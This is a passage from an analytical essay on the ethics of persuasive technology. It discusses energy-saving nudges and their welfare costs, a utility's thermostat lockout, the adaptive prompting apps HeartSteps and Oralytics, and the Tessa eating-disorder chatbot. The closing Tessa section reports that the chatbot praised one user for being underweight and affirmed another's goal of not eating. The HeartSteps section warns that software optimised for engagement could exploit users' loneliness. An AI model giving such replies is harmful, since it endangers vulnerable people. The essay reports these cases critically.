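The first experiment had only about eleven people per condition, so a few unusual participants could have changed the result, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The repetition makes it less likely that the direction of the effect was a fluke. But all four experiments used the same simulated machine, and participants didn't have to pay for the electricity or wear the jeans. The index may also overstate the effect of blame. Someone who has just been blamed for choosing a hot, wasteful setting has plenty of room to reduce it and might well have done so anyway, while someone who has just been praised has little left to save.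 This could explain part of the gap between blame and praise, but not why blame from a robot worked better than a red screen.

The main problem is that ten or so tasks in one sitting can't show how a family would react to a year of criticism from a robot cat, and larger samples would not have solved this. The family might learn better settings, or they might stop using the robot. Midden and Ham found in other work that direct feedback can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when people feel that someone is restricting their choices. They suspect that people take criticism from a machine less personally, but they did not test this. Designers would do well to try a plain energy meter first, since one on a washing machine's control panel had already produced savings of 18% in both laboratory and field studies.

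The robot's aim is not hidden, so the robot is not manipulative on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account. But the word "awful" gives a person much the same information about a washing programme as a dark red screen does, so any extra effect the robot has must come largely from people's dislike of disapproval. Midden and Ham do not report how participants felt about the scolding, so the experiments show its benefit but not whether it upset them.

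### A letter about the neighbours

The home energy report also relies on people's dislike of disapproval, but more mildly and on a much larger scale. It is a one-page letter from a utility. The front compares the household's energy use with that of about 100 nearby homes of similar size, and the back gives energy-saving tips. By mid-2015, the software company Opower was producing these letters for 95 utilities in nine countries, and 15 million households received them regularly.

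A sample letter to an invented customer, Bob Smith, shows how the comparison works. Bob used 27 therms of gas last month. His neighbours used 28 on average, and the benchmark for "efficient neighbors", drawn from the most economical fifth, was 19. Because Bob used slightly less than average, he gets a rating of "good" and one smiley face. He would need to use less than the efficient neighbours to get two. But above the chart he also reads that he used 42% more gas than his efficient neighbours, and elsewhere that the difference costs him $229 over a year.

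All of this is true, but it is a mild case of what Brown calls sneaky persuasion, since "slightly less than average" would be an equally accurate headline and would give Bob less reason to act. The letter does show him the average in the chart. The back offers more ordinary tips, such as opening the blinds on sunny winter days (saving up to $10 a year) or programming the thermostat (up to $65).

Utilities normally run the reports as opt-out programmes, with a telephone number on each letter for leaving. Because nobody has to sign up, the utilities can pick recipients at random and compare their meter readings with those of similar households that get no reports. Programmes typically cut consumption by 1% to 2%. In *When Should Governments Invest More in Nudging?*, Tor and Klick cite an influential 2011 analysis by the economist Hunt Allcott, which found an average cut of 2.03%, or 0.62 kilowatt-hours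 of electricity a day. Over a year that comes to about 226 kilowatt-hours, which they value at $34 in 2021 prices. The percentage is far smaller than the washing machine meter's 18%, but it applies to a whole home's use rather than one appliance's.

The effect also lasts. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that households cut back when each of the first few reports arrived, then slipped until the next one. After a few reports, this cycle faded and the savings became steady, and they were 28% larger in the third and fourth years than in the second. When the utility stopped sending reports to some households after two years, most of the effect persisted for some time. Under Spahn's guidelines, persuasive systems should make themselves unnecessary. This evidence suggests that the reports partly do so, and a utility that followed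 the guideline would eventually stop sending them.

### Reports or a cheque

These figures don't show whether the recipients are better off. A household may save $5 on gas by sitting in a colder room, and may also resent the letter. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, set out to measure the letters' overall effect on recipients by asking them what the letters were worth to them.

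The researchers worked with Central Hudson Gas and Electric, a New York utility that was required by the state to reduce its customers' energy use. From 19,929 households, Opower picked half at random to receive up to four home energy reports between October 2014 and April 2015, while the other half received none. The last report of the winter came with a questionnaire containing seven choices between money and four more reports the following winter.

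One choice was between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus the reports. Anyone who took the reports gave up $1 for them, so the reports must have been worth at least that much to her. To allow for people who disliked them, the list also included a choice between a $10 cheque plus the reports and a $9 cheque alone. Anyone who chose the $9 cheque was paying $1 to avoid the reports. The researchers used the point in the list where a household switched from one option to the other to place its valuation within a range.

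The utility promised to draw one of the seven questions by lottery and carry out the answer, which gave people a reason to reply truthfully. According to Allcott and Kessler's 2016 draft, one question had a 98.6% chance of being drawn, and 94% of people had answered it by choosing the reports. The researchers set these odds because the utility had to keep sending reports to most households to satisfy its regulator. The questionnaire did not mention the odds, so they probably did not affect the answers, but the omission is awkward in a study of how institutions influence people.

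A research firm also telephoned the households up to eight times each, and 24.5% replied by post or telephone. The average household would pay $2.81 for a second winter of reports, after adjustment for differences between households that replied and those that did not.

Recipients' valuations varied widely around the average. J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by a network of researchers who run randomised trials, shows that one in five recipients would pay at least $9 for the reports, while 34% would rather not receive them even free. Over half of this reluctant group put the nuisance at less than a dollar, but about 6% of all respondents would have given up $9 or more to avoid four letters. Renters seemed to value the reports less than owners did, probably because renters can do little about their home's insulation.

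### The welfare calculation

Allcott and Kessler use these valuations to estimate what the second winter of reports did for society as a whole. In simplified notation, their formula is:

ΔW = ΔV − C − R + E

ΔW is the change in social welfare per household. ΔV is the net gain to the recipients from everything that matters to them, including lower bills, effort, discomfort and any pleasure or irritation from the letter. The researchers assume that willingness to pay captures all of this, so they set ΔV at $2.81.

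C is the cost of running the programme. Allcott and Kessler put it at $2.22 per household, made up of $2.06, nearly all for printing and postage, and a $0.16 share of the management costs.

R is the utility's lost net revenue. The reports cut the average gas bill by $4.91. The utility spent less on gas, but $2.53 of the lost income would have helped to pay for costs such as maintenance and meter reading, which do not fall when Bob turns down his heating. The utility can recover the money later through higher prices, so other customers pay part of what he saves.

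E is the environmental damage avoided. Each household used 6.59 hundred cubic feet less gas over the winter. The 2016 draft values the damage at $0.411 per hundred cubic feet, most of it from carbon dioxide and the rest from leaked methane and local air pollution. Multiplying the two gives an E of $2.71 per household.

| Dollars per household, second winter | All costs and benefits | Bill savings as the recipients' gain |
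|---|---|---|
| Gain to recipients (ΔV) | +2.81 | +4.91 |
| Running the programme (C) | −2.22 | −2.22 |
| Lost net revenue (R) | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| Environmental damage avoided (E) | +2.71 | +2.71 |
| Change in social welfare (ΔW) | +0.77 | +2.87 |

The right-hand column follows the energy industry's usual practice of counting the whole reduction in the bill as a gain to the household. This makes the programme look 3.7 times as good as it is. It overstates the gain by $2.10, the difference between the bill savings of $4.91 and the $2.81 that people thought the reports were worth. Allcott and Kessler call this difference the non-energy cost, which includes draught-proofing, time spent adjusting the thermostat, cooler rooms and any guilt. They compare the usual practice to judging a stop-smoking programme only by the money people save on cigarettes, without counting whatever enjoyment they give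 up.

Allcott and Kessler's estimate for the whole industry is rougher, and they call it speculative. If non-energy costs take up the same 43% of bill savings in electricity programmes, the usual method had overstated the total benefit of Opower's reports by about $620 million by January 2017. The result depends heavily on the assumption that these costs rise in proportion to savings. For a typical year of electricity reports, Tor and Klick estimate a net gain of $8.49 per household under that assumption, but $20.63 if the non-energy cost is a small fixed sum.

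The calculation also changes the moral argument for the reports. The environmental gain of $2.71 barely exceeds the lost revenue of $2.53, so the net benefit comes mostly from recipients valuing the letters at more than they cost to send. On these figures, the programme is worthwhile largely because recipients like the letters, and less as a nudge for other people's benefit, even though utilities send them for the sake of the environment.

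That conclusion depends on the price put on carbon. The draft used a social cost of carbon of $40, and doubling the damage from the carbon dioxide alone would add about $1.74 per household, more than tripling the gain. The conclusion depends just as much on how much the letters are worth to the people who did not reply. In their draft, Allcott and Kessler test the extreme case in which the letters are worth nothing to any of them, which lowers the average valuation to $0.60. They consider this unrealistically pessimistic, and people who replied only to the later mailing or the telephone gave similar answers to one another. But using $0.60 in the published calculation turns the gain of $0.77 into a loss of $1.44.

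Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of benefit even among those who answered. It is reliable only if people know what the reports do for them, and most respondents overestimated how much money the reports saved, which would make their valuations too high. It also gives more weight to people with money to spare, who can give up a dollar more easily. And it measures welfare rather than autonomy. Someone might happily pay $9 for reports that influence her in ways she would object to if she understood them.

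### Guilt as a cost

Economists can describe guilt as a kind of tax. If each extra unit of gas makes Bob feel slightly worse about himself, he will use less, just as he would if the price rose. But a tax on gas raises money that a government can spend, while guilt makes Bob worse off without raising any revenue. The economist Edward Glaeser has argued that many nudges are emotional taxes of this kind. Two programmes could therefore save the same amount of gas at the same cost, and one could leave people better off while the other left them miserable.

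The telephone survey in New York suggests that the reports are not mainly such a tax. Asked whether the reports made them feel proud or guilty, 63% of respondents said neither, and 57% felt neither inspired nor pressured. Among those who felt something, pleasant feelings were more common than unpleasant ones. Nearly three quarters agreed that the reports gave useful information. Almost half would like the reports less without the neighbour comparison, and only 11% would like them more.

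However, households that used more gas were more likely to feel guilty or pressured and less likely to feel proud or inspired. A heavy user may be careless, but may also have a large family or someone ill at home. The letter matches homes by size and location rather than by how many people live in them, so such a household could keep getting bad marks for something it cannot change. Noggle's account of manipulation is most useful here, because guilt that does not fit a person's situation is the kind of mistake he has in mind.

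Some experimental evidence also suggests that the comparison itself makes people value the reports less. In randomly chosen questionnaires, the researchers reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours. Willingness to pay was $0.69 lower in that group than in the group with no reminder. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. A reminder about the environment made no clear difference.

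People who felt guilty were willing to pay more for the reports on average, apparently because they also expected larger savings. Once the researchers accounted for those expectations, the link with guilt was no longer significant, but people who felt pressured still valued the reports less. A utility could keep the useful part by telling heavy users what they spend and offering advice, without the smiley faces. Allcott and Kessler did not test reports without the faces, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the saving would be lost.

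### Staying enrolled as consent

By September 2015, after a full winter of letters, 16 of the roughly 10,000 households receiving the reports had phoned to opt out. If the other households resembled those that answered the survey, about 3,400 of them would have preferred not to receive the reports, even for free. In that case, a utility would be wrong to cite the low opt-out rate as near-universal consent.

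Households that disliked the reports had little reason to opt out, since that takes a phone call and throwing away a letter four times a winter takes only seconds. All six households that opted out and also answered the survey placed a negative value on the reports, so opting out was a reliable sign of dislike. But a low opt-out rate is not reliable evidence of approval, because it mainly shows that the programme annoys few people enough to make them act.

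Opt-in enrolment has a similar problem. Opower heavily advertised free reports to 250,000 customers of a large utility in Ohio, and only 1.5% signed up. In New York, two thirds of respondents were happy to receive them. Differences between the two populations may explain some of the gap, but most of the people who ignored the offer in Ohio probably did not object to the letters and just never got round to replying. Allcott and Kessler estimate in their draft that an opt-in programme with so few members would produce about the same total gain as the existing opt-out programme, even on generous assumptions.

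Inertia makes both defaults poor evidence of what people want, so it is sensible to ask them directly. The New York survey did this more or less by accident, and the utility stopped writing to another 146 households because of their answers, about nine times as many as had opted out on their own. A reply card with the first report, offering "keep sending", "stop" and perhaps "without the neighbours", would cost little. Three quarters of households ignored the survey, so the utility would still need a default for most of its customers, but it would have a better idea of how to choose one. The stakes are also low. Presumed consent is much easier to accept for a one-page letter that people can throw away than for software that records their movements.

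### Choosing who receives the letter

If some people value the reports and others dislike them, a utility could try to send them only to the first group. Allcott and Kessler built a prediction model for this and estimated that targeting the reports this way would double the welfare gain. The model uses survey answers to predict which kinds of household value the reports, and meter readings to predict which kinds save gas. The utility would then send reports only where the model predicts the greatest overall benefit. Households could still opt out, but fewer would have reason to.

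As a safeguard, targeting addresses the weakness of opting out by sparing people who would never get round to complaining. Its effect depends on what the utility sets the model to maximise. In the draft, choosing households for energy savings doubled the predicted savings per recipient, while choosing them for welfare raised savings only slightly but increased the overall gain more. Gerarden and Yang (2021), in *Using Targeting to Optimize Program Design*, likewise predict that choosing households for their expected response could double an energy programme's savings. A utility with a legal target for energy savings has good reason to maximise savings rather than welfare, and may then write to the households that respond most, whether or not they like the letters.

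Targeting also needs personal data. The data available on the New York households included income, net worth, age, party affiliation, donations to wildlife charities and a score for how likely they were to pay their debts. A data company supplied most of it. Many people who don't mind a letter about their gas use might well object to this. The utility could use a card to ask customers whether they would like a letter, instead of collecting information without asking and guessing from it.

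Newer programmes use language models to write advice tailored to each person. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025) found that such messages raised people's stated intention to conserve, especially among those who spent less each month. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) measured consumption in a field trial. Electricity use fell by an estimated 0.50 kilowatt-hours per room per day in one treatment group and 0.06 in the other. The relative difference was smaller for hot water, with estimated reductions of 2.64 and 1.88 litres per person per day.

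In the 2026 trial, the people in the more responsive group who cut their consumption most had stronger environmental attitudes and larger budgets than the rest. In the 2025 study, intentions rose most among people with less to spend. The participants may have differed between the studies, but people on tight budgets may also sincerely intend to save electricity and have little left to cut. Programmes that judge personalised messages by what people say they will do could therefore aim them at the wrong households. Neither result shows whether recipients would have paid to receive the messages or to avoid them.

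### A thermostat that customers could not change

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers for several hours, while temperatures in Colorado were around 90°F (32°C) and a power plant was out of service. The customers had joined AC Rewards, a scheme that lets the utility adjust home thermostats on hot days to reduce strain on the grid. Members received $100 for joining and $25 a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022), they could normally override the company's settings, but not during a declared energy emergency.

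In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one member said his thermostat had stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) puts the scheme's membership at about 45,600. WPXI puts it at 22,000, but may have confused membership with the number locked out. WPXI reports that this was the first such lockout in the scheme's six years.

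Xcel pointed out that the programme was voluntary, and on paper it had better consent than the home energy report. Its customers had signed up and taken the money, whereas the households in New York had never agreed to anything. But the members in Colorado could not ignore the lock the way a household can ignore a letter. Because the lock removed an option, it was not a nudge, and without the earlier agreement it would have been coercion.

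How much the agreement justifies depends on what people understood when they made it. For six years, members had been able to override the settings whenever they wanted, and many must have come to think of this as part of the deal, whatever the terms said. Jacobs's separate consents would help. Xcel could have asked members whether it might adjust the thermostat on hot days and, separately, whether it might lock it for several hours in an emergency. It could also have reminded them each summer. Some would have refused the lock, and the company would then have known how much emergency capacity it had. Xcel could also have protected people by allowing an override for anyone the heat might endanger, even if a few abused it.

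The lock can still be defended, because if demand exceeds supply and the grid fails, everyone loses their cooling, including people who are old or ill. Preventing that harm is a stronger justification than avoiding $2.71 worth of pollution. But the defense also depends on whether a request would have been enough. On 7 August 2025, during another hot spell, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to save electricity from 3 p.m. until 10 p.m. and to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher. The 2022 lock had imposed roughly the same temperature, but this time customers could decide for themselves.

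*Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) uses smart-thermostat data to study how households respond to a similar request, in this case to use less heating and set the thermostat to a particular level. In its model, a household normally heats its home until extra warmth is no longer worth the price of the fuel. The request adds a psychological burden to that price, so the household chooses a lower temperature. This is Glaeser's emotional tax again, and it affects only people who care about the request. Everyone is free to refuse, but conscientious people end up with colder homes than neighbours who ignore the request.

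## An exercise app that learns when to prompt: HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a research app that encourages people to walk by sending them suggestions. The original version decided at random whether to send each one. Later versions use reinforcement learning to learn when a suggestion is likely to get a particular person moving, whereas home energy reports go to every household on the utility's schedule. This adaptation makes it harder to say what that person agreed to. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports four deployments of HeartSteps so far, with a fifth in preparation.

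### Deciding by chance

HeartSteps has up to five decision times a day, when it may send a suggestion. In the original version, users chose these times themselves, about two and a half hours apart, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a statistical paper that reuses the trial's data. Say Ruth picks half past five. The app then reads her location, the weather and her recent activity. If her tracker shows that she is already walking, the app sends nothing. Otherwise it decides at random, with a 60% chance of sending a suggestion. Either way, the tracker counts her steps for the next 30 minutes.

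The random draw lets researchers test whether a message has any effect, by comparing Ruth's half-hours after a message with her half-hours after none. If the app always sent a message at half past five, when she usually walked home, nobody could tell whether the message made a difference. Six weeks give researchers up to 210 half-hours per person. Klasnja and colleagues proposed this design, the micro-randomised trial, in 2015 because theories of behaviour change were too vague about when to intervene. An ordinary trial can show that people with an app walk more than people without it, but not which messages were responsible.

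The first HeartSteps trial followed 44 adults for six weeks. The app sometimes suggested a walk and sometimes only a break from sitting. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to a half-hour average of 253, or 14%, though this could still be chance (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

At the start of the study, a walking suggestion added 271 steps and more than doubled the half-hour count, but the effect declined steeply as the study went on. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomised trial with 93 students, also found that its messages had less effect on step counts over time. People may get used to the messages, or the novelty of being in a study may wear off. Either way, a six-week average probably overstates the effect the same message would have in month six.

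Even the early effect was modest. At roughly 100 steps a minute, 271 steps is less than three minutes of walking, and 59 steps is about half a minute. Three average suggestions a day would bring Ruth about 100 steps closer to her target of 8,000. The trial measured only the half-hour after each draw, so these figures don't show whether people walked less later in the evening. Such a small gain may still make a message worth sending, but only if it causes little or no irritation.

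### Learning from the results

The second version, HeartSteps V2, replaced the fixed 60% with a probability that the software recalculates. For each decision time, it estimates how much a prompt would raise Ruth's step count over the next half-hour, given her circumstances. The starting estimate comes from the first trial's data. Every night the software updates its estimates using the prompts it sent that day, the circumstances in which it sent them, and the number of steps that followed. If Ruth tends to walk after prompts at work but ignores them at home, the estimate for work gradually becomes higher than the estimate for home.

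To allow for the burden of repeated prompts, the software also keeps a running tally, which *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) calls the dosage. At each decision time it multiplies the old tally by 0.95, and it adds 1 whenever the app has sent a prompt:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 (after a prompt) or + 0 (after silence)

With five decision times a day, a prompt still counts for 0.77 after a day and 0.17 after a week. If the app prompted Ruth at every decision time, the tally would rise towards 20. A high tally means the app has prompted her often lately and she may be tiring of it.

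The software can't learn from Ruth's data alone how a prompt today affects her walking next week, because one person supplies too few observations and they are too noisy. Gazi and colleagues explain that the researchers therefore estimated these delayed effects from the first trial's data and added them to the calculation. This is a compromise, because the allowance for how much prompting a user can take came from a trial of healthy, sedentary adults, while V2 recruited people with mildly raised blood pressure.

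The software uses its current estimates to calculate the probability that a prompt's benefit exceeds its burden. It then sends the prompt with that probability, kept between 10% and 80%.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that HeartSteps estimates the benefit of prompting Ruth at half past five as 0.20, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.15. The app measures benefit on a logarithmic scale, so 0.20 means about 22% more steps. If it has sent her few prompts lately, the burden of another might be 0.05. The probability that the benefit exceeds this burden is 84%, but the app's upper limit reduces the chance of a prompt to 80%. After a fortnight of frequent prompts, the burden might be 0.25, and the chance of another prompt would fall to 37%.

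Suppose Ruth's own results over the following weeks suggest that prompts at this hour reduce her steps by about 10% (−0.10), again with an uncertainty of 0.15. The old and new estimates are equally precise, so the software averages them to get 0.05, and the uncertainty falls to 0.11.

| Situation | Estimated benefit | Burden | Probability that benefit exceeds burden | Chance of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
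| At first, few recent prompts | 0.20 | 0.05 | 84% | 80% |
| At first, many recent prompts | 0.20 | 0.25 | 37% | 37% |
| Later, few recent prompts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Later, many recent prompts | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3% | 10% |

Real step counts vary much more than this, so the estimates would change more slowly. A user might get unhelpful prompts for weeks before the software has enough evidence to send fewer.

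### Newer trials

Oralytics applies the same approach to brushing teeth. Its users get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and an app that sends prompts. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, the planned messages offered a chance to win a gift for the user or a favourite charity, gave feedback on earlier brushing, or taught something about oral health. The app records each message so that it rarely repeats one.

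In a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles used Oralytics for 70 days each. Twice a day, before each participant's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that an engineering fault made seven participants' data unusable. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) adds that the software revised its prompting policy weekly and that every participant received the system. With no comparison group, the trial can't show whether people brush better with Oralytics than without it.

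The newest HeartSteps pilot lasts three months and is for 60 patients who are finishing or have recently finished cardiac rehabilitation. According to its listing on the trials website DecenTrialz, part of the app is meant to improve how participants feel about physical activity, in the hope that they will stay active for longer. If that works, it may solve the problem of prompts losing their effect over time. But changing people's feelings is more personal than changing their step count over half an hour, so participants should know about this aim before they join.

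### Consent to a pattern nobody knows yet

Someone who joins a trial of HeartSteps V2 can agree to receive suggestions at times that depend on her data, but not to the particular pattern the software will later find, because even the researchers don't know it in advance. If she responds best on days when she has hardly moved, the software will send more prompts on those days, although nobody decided that it should.

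HeartSteps keeps this problem fairly small because its researchers choose in advance which data the software can use. It can't learn to use someone's loneliness unless those data reveal it. A commercial app with access to sleep records, mood logs and messages could learn far more about a user. "We use your data to personalise your reminders" would accurately describe both, which suggests that such statements give users little information.

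Ruth can delete the app, but she can't reject one pattern and keep the rest of the app if she doesn't know that the pattern exists. In *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) argue that users lack the power to withdraw consent when software adapts its own nudges, which is too strong a claim for an app that Ruth can delete. They also ask how a user whose consent was only a default setting would find out that she could take it back.

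*The algorithmic patient* raises the harder problem that software that learns what motivates a person may influence her so smoothly that she feels the decision was entirely her own. If so, asking Ruth whether she felt free won't settle whether she was. The argument is philosophical, and the paper calls for methods that could distinguish feeling free from being free but doesn't supply one. A more practical check would be to show Ruth the pattern ("you walk more when we write on evenings you have spent alone") and ask whether she wants the app to go on using it. If she is appalled, her feeling of freedom is weak evidence that she was free.

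Early versions of Tawakkalna, the Saudi government app, handled movement permits and health status checks during the pandemic, so many people had little choice about installing it, and their consent was doubtful from the start. The app now offers more than 1,000 services and sends voluntary prompts about vaccination, chronic illness and organ donation. About fourteen of the 24 experts interviewed for *The role of behavioral nudges in sustaining public health engagement* thought that memories of the pandemic still affected how users react. One said that red notifications make people anxious because they associate them with COVID. The fact that someone once needed the app to move around is a poor reason to assume they welcome its advice on organ donation.

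### What the software maximises

HeartSteps V2 and V3 aimed to maximise the logarithm of the step count in the half-hour after a decision, plus the estimate of later effects. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This favours prompts at moments when people would otherwise barely move, which is sensible for a sedentary group. But the half-hour window can reward prompts that only change when people walk. If a prompt gets Ruth to take her walk at half past five instead of seven, the software records a success even though her total for the day hasn't changed.

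Gazi and colleagues mention that the software's reward may also include how people feel about physical activity and how much they engage with the app. Engagement matters because an app can't help people who ignore it. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* counts 37 people in the first trial's data and excludes ten of them because they never interacted with the app.

But engagement can also replace health as the target. Suppose one prompt sends Ruth out for a walk with her phone in her pocket, while another makes her open the app four times to see whether she has overtaken her neighbour. Software rewarded for app openings will learn to send the second. A company that sells subscriptions may see nothing wrong with this, especially if it reports both outcomes as "active users". Tawakkalna's managers track daily active users, the share of notifications that people open, and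 completed vaccination bookings, but only the bookings give them much information about health.

Studies of engagement also tend to leave out people who gave up. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analysed ten participants in a year-long HeartSteps trial, chosen partly because they were missing less than 40% of their data. That makes sense for fitting a statistical model, but the results don't cover people who stopped using the tracker.

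Oralytics separates the health outcome from the reward its software learns from. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes the reward as a design choice that researchers can adjust to help the algorithm learn. In Oralytics, the reward is toothbrushing quality minus a penalty for the delayed effects of prompts, which the paper calls a crude approximation. The outcome of interest is still brushing quality, so researchers can check whether brushing improves as the reward rises. Developers of any app that rewards its software for engagement should publish the same comparison between the reward and the health outcome.

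### Limits on prompting

HeartSteps keeps the probability of sending a prompt between 10% and 80% at each decision time. These limits help researchers more than they protect users, because researchers can learn from a decision only if it could have gone either way. With five decision times a day, the upper limit still allows an average of four prompts a day, and the lower limit means that someone who isn't helped by prompts still gets an average of one every two days. Gazi and colleagues acknowledge that keeping decisions random probably reduced the benefit to participants in exchange for data to improve the next version. Volunteers in a trial can reasonably accept this trade-off, but a paying customer has good reason to want a lower limit of zero.

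A daily or weekly cap on messages protects the user more directly. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe checks on the algorithms in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which covers the trials of Oralytics and of MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use among young adults. Staff or software checked whether the algorithm was assigning an unreasonable number of prompts and whether its probabilities stayed within their limits. Neither check found a problem in either trial. That is mildly reassuring about the algorithms, but it doesn't show how well the checks would catch a real fault.

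The faults that occurred were more mundane. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled, because another part of the system hadn't waited long enough to collect the schedules. On the first day of MiWaves, researchers removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm, and one person received the decision meant for another. The teams fixed the problems within about a day. When the Oralytics algorithm was unavailable, the app used the latest schedule stored on the participant's phone.

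If the software couldn't make a schedule or a decision, both systems sent a prompt with a probability of 50%. This kept the trial running and produced usable data, and Trella and colleagues count it as a safeguard for participants. But for an ordinary user, sending nothing would often be the better fallback, since missing a day's reminders to brush isn't an emergency. Apps that remind people to take essential medicine are an exception.

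All these checks are designed to detect malfunctions. An algorithm that learned to prompt Ruth on her loneliest evenings would pass them all, because it would send a normal number of prompts with permitted probabilities. To catch this, someone would have to look at what the algorithm had learned and ask whether users would mind.

Blocking prompts at certain times is useful because it works even if nobody knows what the software has learned. HeartSteps sends nothing while the user is driving, an obvious safety rule. Ruth could also block Sunday evenings without explaining why. This wouldn't help a user who hasn't noticed that Sunday evenings are a problem, but a block is easy to set up and understand, and nothing the software learns can override it.

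Renewed consent is harder to get right. Some of the experts on Tawakkalna wanted apps to ask for consent again periodically. But users would soon dismiss a monthly checkbox like any other notification, and about two thirds of the same experts said that repetitive messages were losing their effect. It would be better to ask when something changes. Between deployments, the HeartSteps team has added sensors, changed the desired outcome and recruited different kinds of patients. New trial participants can consent to the new version, but a commercial company could make similar changes in a software update without Ruth noticing. An update that lets the software read her sleep data, or that rewards it for engagement, should not take effect until she agrees.

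Almost half of the experts believed that users would feel less manipulated if the app explained why it had sent each prompt. They were professionals, not users, so this is informed opinion rather than a test result. HeartSteps could feasibly give a truthful explanation because the software relies on few facts. It might read, "You often walk after a message at this time, and we haven't written much this week." It should also mention that chance played a part. An explanation that merely sounds friendly ("because we care about your heart") would be another piece of persuasion. An accurate reason would be much harder to give in apps where a language model writes the messages.

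One of the experts also suggested that users should be able to "nudge the system back". A button marked "fewer of these" would let Ruth do that and tell the software how much she minds the prompts. V2 had to estimate this from other people's step counts.

### Asking questions instead of setting targets

All these safeguards assume that the software should try to get Ruth to walk. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, proposes that software should instead help people think about their own experience at a pace they control. He advises designers of persuasive technology to replace target behaviours with questions that let people choose their own direction. Instead of suggesting a ten-minute walk round the block, Ruth's app might ask which of last week's walks she enjoyed and why. She might conclude that she likes walking with a friend and doesn't care about 8,000 steps.

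Akhtar examined 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 and scored each from 0 to 14 on how well it supported reflection. The score covers, for example, who sets the pace, whether the system leaves people to interpret their own experience, and what happens to their data. The 20 persuasive systems had the lowest average, 3.8, compared with 8.8 for slow and playful designs such as a box that occasionally prints an old photograph. In 11 of the 20, the system controlled when people interacted with it. Playful Bottle, which encouraged office workers to drink water and let their colleagues see how much they had drunk, had one of the lowest scores.

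These scores don't show that persuasive technology harms anyone. Akhtar points out that a persuasive system can do its job very well and still score low, because its designers had a different aim. He also chose the systems as notable examples rather than at random, and notifications automatically count against a system on one of the seven scales, which partly builds the result into the scoring. The two coders agreed on who set the pace in only 62% of cases before they discussed their differences. Systems that let users set the pace scored better overall, but among the persuasive systems alone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

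The study's privacy data depend less on these judgements. In 56 of the 134 cases, the published paper did not report what happened to the data, emotions or reflections that the system collected. Privacy matters for the proposed alternative too, because an honest answer about why Ruth stayed in all weekend is more intimate than a step count. Akhtar's conditions rule out covert use of such answers, so an app that asked about her weekend and then used her reply to time its prompts without telling her would not meet them.

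Questions can also imply a goal. "What stopped you from walking yesterday?" implies that the user should have walked. Akhtar excludes systems that ask people to reflect only so that they will comply with somebody else's goal, which would rule out much health coaching. That may be too strict for a patient recovering from a heart attack, who probably wants to walk more and whose doctors have good reason to recommend it.

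A walking app could use some of Akhtar's proposal. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes HeartSteps II, a year-long trial in which participants plan how they will be active and set their own activity goals, and the app sends randomly timed suggestions. A more reflective version would keep the planning, drop the automatic suggestions and let Ruth decide when she wants a question. Whether Ruth would walk as much is unknown, since Akhtar did not measure health outcomes. To find out, researchers would have to give each version to a separate group and follow both for long enough to see whether the effect of the prompts fades. A micro-randomised trial would be a poor fit, because sending the questions at random would stop Ruth from choosing when to receive them.

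## An eating-disorder chatbot that gave dieting advice: Tessa

The HeartSteps researchers run their own app, so they know when it changes. Responsibility for Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, was more divided. University researchers wrote its conversations, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it on its website, and the company Cass (formerly X2AI) ran the software. In May 2023, NEDA withdrew Tessa because it had given people advice on losing weight.

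### A scripted course on body image

Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The course adapted an older online programme that worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants. Moderators cost money, so the researchers hoped that a chatbot could provide some of the encouragement.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa's introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, critical comments and bingeing. The team wrote the replies in advance. The company's software automatically classified users' messages as positive or negative to help select a reply, and it started a crisis module when it detected phrases such as "hurting myself".

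A script limits what a chatbot can output, but the reply may still be wrong for what the user has just written. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One user answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and the scripted reply praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. Another gave "Don't eat" as her healthy eating goal, and the reply invited her to pat herself on the back. The team later replaced this with a reply that thanked the user for thinking about the question, which neither praised nor challenged the goal.

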